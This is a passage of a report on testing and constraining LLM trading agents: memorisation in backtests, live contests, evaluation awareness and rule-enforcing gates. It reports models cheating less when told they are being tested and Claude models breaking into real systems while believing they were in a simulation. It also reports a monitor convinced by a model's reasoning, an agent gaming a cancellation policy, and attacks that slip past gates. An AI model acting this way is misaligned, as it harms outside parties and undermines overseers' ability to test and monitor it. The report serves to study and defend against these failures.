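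Results for later models are mixed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task and divided the tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers. In the stop tier, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it solved at least once. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent in the stop tier than in the go tier, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent in the go tier. In the divert tier, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. An agent's reliability on one kind of task is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability on another.

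A firm can't infer an agent's reliability from how good its decisions are. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models. They found no statistically significant difference in decision quality, but large differences between model families in how often a model repeated its own choice.

### What a thousand clean trials prove

Without logic to read, a firm has to estimate an agent's failure rate from trials. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

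```
(1 - p)^n       = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p)   = ln 0.05, which is about -3
p               ≈ 3/n     (for small p, ln(1 - p) is about -p)
```

This is the rule behind the 0.3% bound for 1,000 clean days in the first section. If an agent with that bound then makes 100,000 decisions, the test is compatible with about 300 failures:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 decisions |
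|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the agent's true failure rate may be much lower. But a test with no failures can easily miss rare ones. An agent that fails once in 10,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, and would still be expected to fail ten times in 100,000 decisions. If one of the 1,000 trials does fail, the bound rises to about 0.47%, or 470 failures in 100,000 decisions. A proof over all inputs covers rare cases too, provided its assumptions hold.

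The trials must also be independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that repeated runs of an agent are often correlated, so multiplying their success rates gives the wrong probability that all of them succeed. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 100 market situations with ten runs each. If the situation alone decides whether the agent fails, the firm has only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, which allows 3,000 failures.

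The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but p depends on the model, the prompt, the tools, the data and the market. Fish and colleagues got clearly different prices by changing a few sentences in the prompt. A firm therefore can't assume that p is unchanged after it edits its prompt or gets a new model from its supplier. European rules would treat many of these edits as material changes that require new tests, and the calculation supports retesting.

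Comparing the old and new versions is of limited help. If they make the same decision in all 1,000 cases of a random sample, then by the same formula they may still differ in up to 0.3% of cases, and each difference could be a new failure. The firm would have to add 0.3 percentage points to its old bound. To limit this addition to 0.001 points, it would need 300,000 cases, as many as for a new test at that level.

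The market can change p even when the agent stays the same. A pricing agent may have passed its trials against a rival that ran a simple program. If the rival switches to an LLM agent, or merely rewrites its prompt, the tested agent will receive price histories that did not appear in its trials. Its owner may not learn of the switch for months. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions move away from those of the original test.

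## Backtests and simulations of language-model investors

A trading firm that wants to run thousands of trials needs thousands of realistic situations, which it can take from decades of recorded prices or create in a simulated market. Both methods suit a coded rule, which responds only to the data it reads. But an LLM may have learned in training what happened after the historical date used in a test, and it may detect that a market is simulated.

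### Remembering what happened next

The section on India describes a rule that compares a share's ten-day and twenty-day average prices. To backtest that rule's decision on Nvidia for January 20, 2023, a firm gives it Nvidia's prices up to January 19. If a programmer accidentally includes the closing price of January 20, the rule trades on information from the future. Analysts call this look-ahead bias, and a reviewer can find it by checking which prices the code reads.

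Suppose the firm gives the same prices to an LLM whose training data runs to October 2023. The prompt contains nothing from after January 19, but the training data probably includes articles about how much Nvidia's shares rose that year. If the model buys Nvidia because of those articles, the backtest shows a profit that depends on information no investor had at the time. Checking the prompt won't reveal the problem, because the leaked information is in the model's weights.

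An agent with no forecasting skill can look good in a backtest if it remembers a few past price moves. Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% every day, and an agent bets $10,000 each day on the direction. If it guesses, it makes nothing on average. If it remembers the direction on 25 of the year's 250 trading days and guesses on the rest, it makes $2,500 on average, a return of 25%. It is right on only about 55% of days, so its accuracy would not look suspicious.

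LLMs remember a lot about recent markets. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 2,000 questions about the period from January 2022 to June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares reacted to particular events. An answer earned full marks if, for example, it was within 1% of Nvidia's closing price of $229.73 on March 15, 2022.

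Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date doesn't seem to work. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that when Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked an LLM for past values of economic and financial variables, it often reproduced them almost exactly, even when they masked the data or told it to respect historical boundaries. A model may also apply such an instruction to the wrong facts. A Federal Reserve study described in *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) found that LLMs recall the dates of economic releases only roughly, and are sometimes off by several days.

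### Returns after the training data ends

To see how much memory contributes to returns, Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published trading agents on companies in the Nasdaq-100 index. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. That data could cover the first test period, the middle six months of 2021, but not the second, the last six months of 2024. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second.

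The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of a safe investment by how much returns vary, fell by 51% to 62%. The study describes the later returns as a "statistical zero", but the agents still earned 28% to 50% of their earlier returns. Memory may not explain the whole drop. The second period could have been harder to predict even though the market rose by a similar amount, and developers may have tuned the agents on older data.

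Another experiment in the study better isolates the effect of memory. The researchers gave two small models extra training on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, and the Llama model's from 55% to 77%. The same training reduced their accuracy on data they had not seen by 22% and 18% of its previous level, respectively.

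The researchers also falsified the agents' inputs, for instance by deleting earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. The agents kept the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. This does not prove that the agents recite what they have memorised, although Li, Zeng and colleagues say it does. An agent that always recommended buying would never change its prediction either, and it would need no memory.

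### Twenty years and many more stocks

Besides memory, the choice of stocks and test periods has helped LLM investors look good in backtests. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers had tested most of them on a few famous stocks over short periods. The published test of an agent called TradingAgents covered three stocks for three months. Developers who choose Tesla and Amazon because they are well known are choosing companies that have already done well and leaving out those that failed, which is called survivorship bias.

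The researchers first repeated a published test of two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, covering October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% return on Tesla shares, but in the repeat FinMem returned 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both results beat holding the shares, which would have lost 20%.

They then tested the agents on data from 2004 to 2024. In each period, they picked stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 index at the time, including some that later left the stock market. This table shows results for randomly chosen stocks and for stocks that had recently risen:

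| Strategy | Yearly return, random stocks | Sharpe ratio | Yearly return, recent winners | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinAgent (LLM) | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem (LLM) | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| ARIMA (statistical forecast) | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| Crossing averages (coded rule) | 0.4% | −0.30 | 2.1% | −0.25 |

FinAgent earned the highest return on recent winners, but its results varied so much that its Sharpe ratio was well below that of holding the shares. Neither agent showed a statistically significant gain beyond what its exposure to the market explained. Although anyone can read and rerun the coded rule, which resembles the Nvidia example, it had the lowest Sharpe ratio in both tests.

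These models may have memorized parts of the test data too. Li, Kim and colleagues note that this would have helped the LLM agents, which still did worse than buying and holding. Perhaps the models memorized much more about Nvidia in 2023 than about an average company in 2006, which would explain why memorization mattered so much in one study and so little in the other. Neither study tested this explanation.

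### What the remedies cost

*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, argues that economists can manage leakage by choosing the model and research design carefully. A prediction is a fair test only if the researcher has some guarantee about what text the model has seen, and suppliers of the best models rarely give one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix that includes text from the internet and private datasets, and says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026.

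A firm could test the model only on what happened after that date. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, this gave a firm about 43 trading days of data. When its successor, Fable 5.2, came out in early November, there were about 90. A firm that always wants the newest model will therefore never have much clean data, and that data may not include a crash.

Other methods try to make the older data usable. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a statistical test for whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. A firm can use the test to identify backtests it shouldn't trust, but the test doesn't remove the leakage. *MemGuard-Alpha* examines filters that try to detect which trading signals come from text in the training data, and stresses their limits.

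Li, Zeng and colleagues propose having the LLM write a trading rule, then searching for versions of the rule whose decisions change when the market data is altered. From July 2024 to June 2025, this system beat nine others on all six assets tested. It made 37% on Apple shares, while the shares themselves fell 3%. One year and six assets are not much evidence, and writing code was not enough by itself. An LLM that remembers a boom in technology shares can write a rule that favours them. A version of the system that only wrote code gave the same answer on altered Apple data 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the full system.

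Long backtests of language-model investors are also expensive. Testing one stock over 20 years requires about 5,000 daily decisions. At 28 cents a call, the average for the investing system in the previous section, a single run would cost about $1,400. A coded rule can make as many decisions in seconds for almost nothing.

### Overfitting in coded rules

Coded strategies also have a long record of misleading backtests. If a firm tries many rules on the same data and keeps the best one, its performance may just be luck. This problem is called overfitting, or data snooping. With the Nvidia rule, for example, a programmer who tried ten lengths for the short average and ten for the long one would be testing 100 rules.

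The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Over T years, luck typically moves a worthless rule's yearly Sharpe ratio by about 1/√T in either direction, or about 0.45 over five years. The best of many such rules will look much better than that:

| Worthless rules tried | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best one over five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |

This calculation assumes the rules are independent. Rules with nearly the same averages make nearly the same trades, so trying 100 of them would have a smaller effect. Even so, the best of ten unrelated worthless rules would look better than buying and holding did in the table of 20-year results.

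The usual protection is to lock away some of the data, develop the rule on the rest, and run it once on the locked data. A rule with only two adjustable numbers can't store two years of prices, so the locked data is a new test. But Li, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that such checks often fail in finance. A firm that dislikes the result can also change the rule and try again. And a programmer who writes a rule in 2026 knows that markets crashed in 2008, and may choose a rule that would have avoided the crash.

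A firm can count how many coded rules it tried and make the test stricter to match, but it has no comparable way to list what an LLM has memorized. Holding out the prices of 2023 does not help if the model's training data included text about them, and data that is clean today may be in the next model's training set. LLM agents can also be overfitted in the ordinary way, because every prompt that a developer tries on the same year of prices is another chance to get a good result by luck.

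### Live trials

A live trial avoids leakage because a model's training data can't include future prices. In October 2025 a lab called Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a contest in which six LLMs each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that models can score well on fixed tests through memorisation. The lab wanted to know whether an LLM could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

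The season ended on November 3. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that it lasted just over a fortnight and that all the models had the same prompts. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
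| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. The contest is weak evidence of which model trades best, because the winner depended on when it ended. DeepSeek did not win, but partway through the season it was leading with a gain of 46%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*.

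*Zero alpha*, a blog post, compares the models' results with simulated random trading and finds that none of them did better than random. It is also unsurprising that two of the six models finished ahead, since at least two would do so 89% of the time if each had an independent 50% chance.

The formula for luck shows how long a convincing trial would have to be. For a result to stand out, a strategy's Sharpe ratio S should be at least twice the typical effect of luck:

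```
S  >  2 / √T        so        T  >  4 / S²
```

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, takes about four years to distinguish from luck. Over two weeks, only a ratio above ten would stand out. Alpha Arena also ran each model only once, and Wang found that two runs of the same model on the same data can give quite different returns.

Nof1 claimed little more than this. According to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, its founder said that LLMs handle numerical price data badly, although they received only that kind of data in the contest. He planned another round with better prompts and more statistical rigour.

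Researchers have since built live tests that can run for longer. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Market Arena, an ongoing test of complete trading agents across several markets. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) offers a live trading environment as an alternative to tests with fixed questions. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests how well LLMs estimate economic figures before their official release. This is a less direct test of trading, but an estimate can be checked as soon as the official figure comes out, whereas a profitable trade may have been lucky.

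All live tests produce evidence only in real time. Fish and colleagues could return their simulated pricing market to an earlier period thousands of times and change one sentence. Researchers cannot rerun the real market this way or make it crash during a trial.

### Telling a test from real use

Testers can make a simulated market crash whenever they want, and the model can't have memorised the prices because they are invented. But the agent may recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

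In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

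The models also raised many false alarms. In one part of the study, they classed real conversations as tests 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and 60% of the time when Gemini models had. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure whether models can recognise a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models and found signals in all of them that separated test prompts from real ones.

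A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, and how much recognition affects behaviour may be changing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

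Fable 5.2 may behave better when it is told that it is being tested. In November, peralice gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Both versions of the task were also tests, so neither figure measures how often the model cheats in real use. But the gap between 7% and 34% suggests that a firm testing such an agent in an obvious simulation could greatly underestimate how often it will cheat once deployed.

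Anthropic's audits suggest a similar trend. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's threshold for test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A transcript reaches the threshold only if the model's internals connect the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

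A coded strategy can also behave differently in a test than in the market, but only if its code responds to something that differs between the two. A reviewer can look for a line of code that checks for a test, but nobody can search an LLM's weights that way.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

An agent can also make the opposite mistake, as in the four incidents from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment described in the section on Knight. In each, a Claude model searching for information hidden on a practice computer broke into real outside systems, although its prompt said it had no internet access.

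The models made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran that moment, it usually carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it from ending the task, and it went on to treat outside systems as part of the exercise.

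Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it. Anthropic reran part of its transcript with different evidence:

| What Anthropic added | Runs in which the model accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's message forbidding access | 0% |

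This model's behaviour changed a lot when it recognised that it lacked permission, but hardly at all when it recognised that the target was real. A test that only checked whether the model could recognise a real system would have missed the problem.

Anthropic suspects that training contributed to the mistaken belief. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in one. A monitor meant to catch the mistake can adopt the same belief. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an LLM, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the situation was simulated.

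Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. None had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. The company has since added such tests and, in the Fable 5.1 system card, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". A false statement in the prompt can't explain every case, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

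When newer models took severely harmful actions in a simulated version of the exercise, they did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they believed it was real. Better engineering can reduce this limitation of the new tests but not remove it.

A simulated market has the same limit. An agent might take large risks there because no money is at stake, or obey its limits because it expects someone to be checking. The firm doesn't know which, so it can't correct its results by adding a margin for error. In live trading, an agent could make the opposite mistake and treat a real market as a test. If a share lost most of its value within minutes, the agent might conclude that a tester had made up the prices, become careless, and lose real money. No one has yet shown this in a trading agent, but the research model believed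 something at least as far-fetched, that the whole internet had been replicated.

European rules require firms to keep tests separate from live trading, but a firm can still feed an agent live prices and hold back its orders. The prices are then real, and the model can't have seen them in training. However, the firm still has to invent the messages confirming that orders have been filled, which could reveal the test to the agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model doesn't have. Hiring an outside evaluator may not solve the problem either. The same paper mentions one that declined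 to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

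## Fixed limits on an agent's actions

A firm can limit an agent's actions even if it can't predict them. An LLM agent affects the outside world only by calling tools, so the firm can send every call through a gate. A gate is ordinary code that permits, alters or refuses a call before it takes effect. The hard blocks that European trading firms must have are gates of this kind. People can read the gate's code, test it and prove properties of it, whichever model the agent uses.

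### Rules outside the model

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed an early language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, the rule pauses the agent and requires the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the model to reconsider.

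Wang and colleagues tested the rule language on several agents, including a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds on average to finish a task.

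Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that runs outside the agent's code and checks every tool call against the customer's rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. Rules in the original language, Cedar, apply to one call at a time, but many of the limits that firms want, such as a cap on a running total, concern several actions together (InfoQ, 2026). AWS therefore added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls.

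AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example of a share-trading rule that permits a sale if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. The rule doesn't use up the approval, so an agent with one approval for 1,000 shares could sell 1,000 shares repeatedly until the hour ended. AWS documents a separate pattern for single-use approvals.

### The share sale behind a gate

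The investor in the first section wanted to sell 10,000 shares, at no less than $49.50, and in any minute no more than 10% of the previous minute's volume. Suppose an LLM agent proposes the orders and this gate checks them:

```
sold = 0     # shares the exchange has reported as sold
open = 0     # shares in orders that are still unresolved

when the agent proposes to sell q shares at limit price p:
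    refuse unless q is a whole number above zero
    refuse if p < 49.50
    refuse if sent_this_minute + q > last_minute_volume // 10
    refuse if sold + open + q > 10000
    otherwise add q to open and to sent_this_minute, and send the order

when the exchange reports f shares sold:       open -= f, sold += f
when the exchange reports c shares cancelled:  open -= c
```

The count `sent_this_minute` resets to zero each minute. The gate also sends each order with an instruction to cancel any part that does not sell at once, so an order from one minute can't sell in the next. The gate rejects every other kind of trade.

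With the market data from the first section, an agent that makes several mistakes might produce this record, assuming that every order the gate sends fills completely:

| Minute | Volume cap | Proposal | Result | Sold so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 at $49.80 | Sent | 4,200 |
| 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 at $49.80 again | Refused, over the volume cap | 4,200 |
| 2 | 6,500 | 5,000 at $49.46 | Refused, below the price floor | 4,200 |
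| 3 | 7,100 | 7,100 at $49.62 | Refused, total would be 11,300 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 5,800 at $49.62 | Sent | 10,000 |

In minute 3 the gate could instead have cut the order from 7,100 shares to 5,800. That is safe here because a smaller order can't break any of the limits, but the gate would have to report the reduced size to the agent.

The proof about total sales now works for the LLM agent. Write T for `sold + open`:

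- At the start, T = 0.
- A refused proposal leaves T unchanged. A permitted one raises T by q, and the gate permits it only if T + q is at most 10,000.
- A reported sale moves shares from `open` to `sold`, so T stays the same. A cancellation lowers T.

T therefore never exceeds 10,000. Shares sold but not yet reported by the exchange still count as open, so actual sales never exceed T. The proof does not depend on how the agent chose q, so the limit would hold even if the model misread the volume, picked numbers at random or followed instructions that a stranger had planted in a web page.

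The proof depends on the check that q is above zero. Without it, an agent that had sold all 10,000 shares could propose selling −5,000, which would lower T to 5,000 and allow the agent to sell another 5,000.

The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to trade from the account and that a single gate handles one proposal at a time. With 5,800 shares left, two orders for 5,800 could both pass if the gate checked them at the same moment.

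The gate also needs data that the agent can't change. According to AWS, a Cedar rule has access only to the inputs to the tool call. That is enough for the price floor, because the price is part of the order. But if the agent also filled in the market volume as an input, the volume cap would depend on the model again, so the firm has to take the volume directly from the market.

A Dogwood rule can add up the quantities in earlier orders, but only within one session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that whoever calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier and can reset a count by starting a new session. Changing a history-based rule also ends any open sessions, and the next session starts with an empty history. If a compliance officer edited such a rule after the agent had sold 4,200 shares, the agent could then sell another 10,000. A firm that needs a strict limit should keep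 the count in its own order system.

A gate cannot make the agent sell, because an agent that proposes nothing never breaks a limit. The firm could let the original share-selling program take over at 3 p.m. and sell any remaining shares under the same limits.

### Checking the plan as well as each step

A gate that only refuses actions can leave an agent stuck. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the agent write a plan and checking the plan before the agent acts. The paper tests the system on airline and retail customer service and on work with files and documents.

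Soteria's rules are logical formulas about the record of tool calls. One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not yet flown any part of it:

```
for every call c to Cancel there is a call d to NoFlownCheck with
    d earlier than c
    d.reservation = c.reservation
    d.result = true
```

Rules can also require that a value come from a particular source. For example, a refund amount must come from a reservation the agent looked up, so the model can't invent it.

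The plan is a small program that lists the tool calls and the conditions for choosing between branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that each call gets valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys every rule. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. Ready-made plans for common procedures made it much easier to produce a plan that passed. In one test, Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans that could use them, but only 38 of 60 that could not.

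The proof assumes that the tools behave as described and that any step left to the model's judgment meets its stated conditions, which Soteria checks at run time. The plan also can't contain loops, so it can't repeat a step until every share is sold. The induction about the share sale has no such restriction.

The proof covers the plan, but the model can depart from the plan, so a second component, the monitor, checks every call just before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record and evaluates the rules. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation before making a required check, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The agent can then make that check and try again. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in a fully verified plan.

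The monitor is essential. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations with verified plans but no monitor, and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. With the monitor, neither committed any. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study:

| Tasks | Violations without checks | Completed without a violation, no checks | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
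| Airline | 11 | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 17 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 34 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested, but the study counted only violations of the 98 formulas that the monitor enforces. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. The count therefore shows that the monitor worked, but people still have to judge whether the formulas match the airline's policy.

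The higher success rates are more informative. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a retail request and then passed the customer to a person instead of acting. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when. Its advantage over AgentSpec, a simpler gate, is less certain. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

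With Opus, planning also added a median of 2.7 seconds to each turn of an airline conversation and raised the average cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80. The monitor's own checks added almost no delay. An agent that trades once a minute could tolerate the planning delay, but one that quotes prices continuously could not.

### What a check can see

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules a gate can enforce without ever blocking a lawful action. A violation has to happen at some definite step, and the gate has to be able to recognise that step from its record and the facts available to it. Requirements on an agent therefore fall into three groups:

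| What the check has to see | Share sale | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Price of at least $49.50 | No refunds above $500 |
| A sequence of actions | No more than 10,000 shares in total | No outside e-mails after opening a confidential file |
| Purpose or context | No selling because of a secret tip | No personal information in e-mails to strangers |

Attackers can exploit a gate that checks only single actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time by using a series of calls that each look harmless but together cause harm. It also finds that the value of checking sequences of calls depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express.

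Insider trading belongs in the third group. Alpha, the simulated trader that acted on a merger tip, could have made its purchase even behind a gate that limited price, order size and total position. Another trader could lawfully have sent the same order after reading a public earnings report, so nothing in the order itself shows that it is illegal.

A firm can turn part of this requirement into a rule about sequences by forbidding trades in a company's shares once the agent has read confidential information about that company. Rules in FORGE, a system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can trace where information came from, even across several agents. With the right records, such a rule could still apply if a research agent read the tip and passed a summary to a trading agent. But someone has to label the tip as confidential first, and Alpha's tip came in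 an ordinary message from a colleague. The rule would also block a purchase that the agent had good reasons to make based on public information, because the record shows that the agent read the tip but not whether the tip affected its decision.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes between recorded events, the true state of the world and what the agent's context supported when it acted. A check based on what the context supported could flag a purchase with no public justification in the record. It would miss a purchase that had a public justification but was actually made because of a private tip, since the method does not infer the model's beliefs.

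An agent can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose, as a case from the Soteria study shows. The airline allowed cancellations of business-class reservations, among others. With no gate in place, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the reservation, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy does not permit. Soteria would have blocked this attempt because the agent never checked whether the customer had flown. But an agent that upgraded the customer, looked up the reservation again and made that check would satisfy both of Soteria's cancellation rules. The airline could forbid cancellations after an upgrade, but that would also stop customers who had upgraded in good faith and later changed their plans from cancelling.

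For requirements like these, a firm can have a person or another LLM judge each action, but both make mistakes. Ray shows that for a given set of information there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions, and that combining several judges who see the same information can't improve on it. An agent may also respond to a refusal by rewording its proposal. If a judge misses 5% of illegal proposals and its errors are independent, an agent that tries up to 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting one through. Testing the judge on single proposals would not reveal this.

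### Writing the rules

Compliance staff know what a policy means but may not be able to write it as code, so in many of these systems an LLM drafts the rules. He et al. used an LLM for a first draft, then compared the rules with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks.

Even a short rule can differ from the policy behind it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. AWS can use automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too strict, or can never apply, but whether a refund of exactly $500 should be allowed depends on what the author meant.

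LLMs make larger mistakes too. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write safety rules for the household robot. About 96% of the instructions its rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous ones. One rule banned pouring any liquid, so the robot could no longer water a plant. In a driving test, a rule meant to limit speed in fog or rain applied only to the fast lane. Newer models would probably do better, but someone still has to check their rules.

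A formal proof doesn't remove this problem. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to turn a safety request into a Python function and a list of conditions that the function must meet. The Nagini verifier then proved that the function met them. But the LLM also wrote the conditions, so a person has to confirm that they express the original request.

VeriGuard has another weak point when the agent is running, because it relies on an LLM to extract the function's inputs from the agent's text. In an example from VeriGuard's own prompt, the text gives one person's e-mail address but only the name of a second person, and the extracted list includes an address for her that is not in the text. If that guess were wrong, the verified function would approve an e-mail to one address while the agent sent it to another. The share-sale gate avoids this by checking the same number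 that it sends to the exchange.

In tests with four models, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, and VeriGuard reduced this to zero. An LLM that judged each action also stopped every attack, so the proof was not necessary for that result. But VeriGuard let agents finish more of their legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63% of their tasks, compared with 40% under the LLM judge.

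*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing the rules. One method is to break a rule on purpose and see whether any test fails. For example, an engineer could change the share-sale gate's limit on total sales from 10,000 to 100,000. If every test still passes, none of them checks that limit.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing an action can do harm as well. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash agents under attack:

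| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the problem and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the problem helped the agents finish their work, but it kept them safe only when the gate also blocked the call.

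*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small Python checks could raise an agent's task success by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted its data and made the task impossible to complete.

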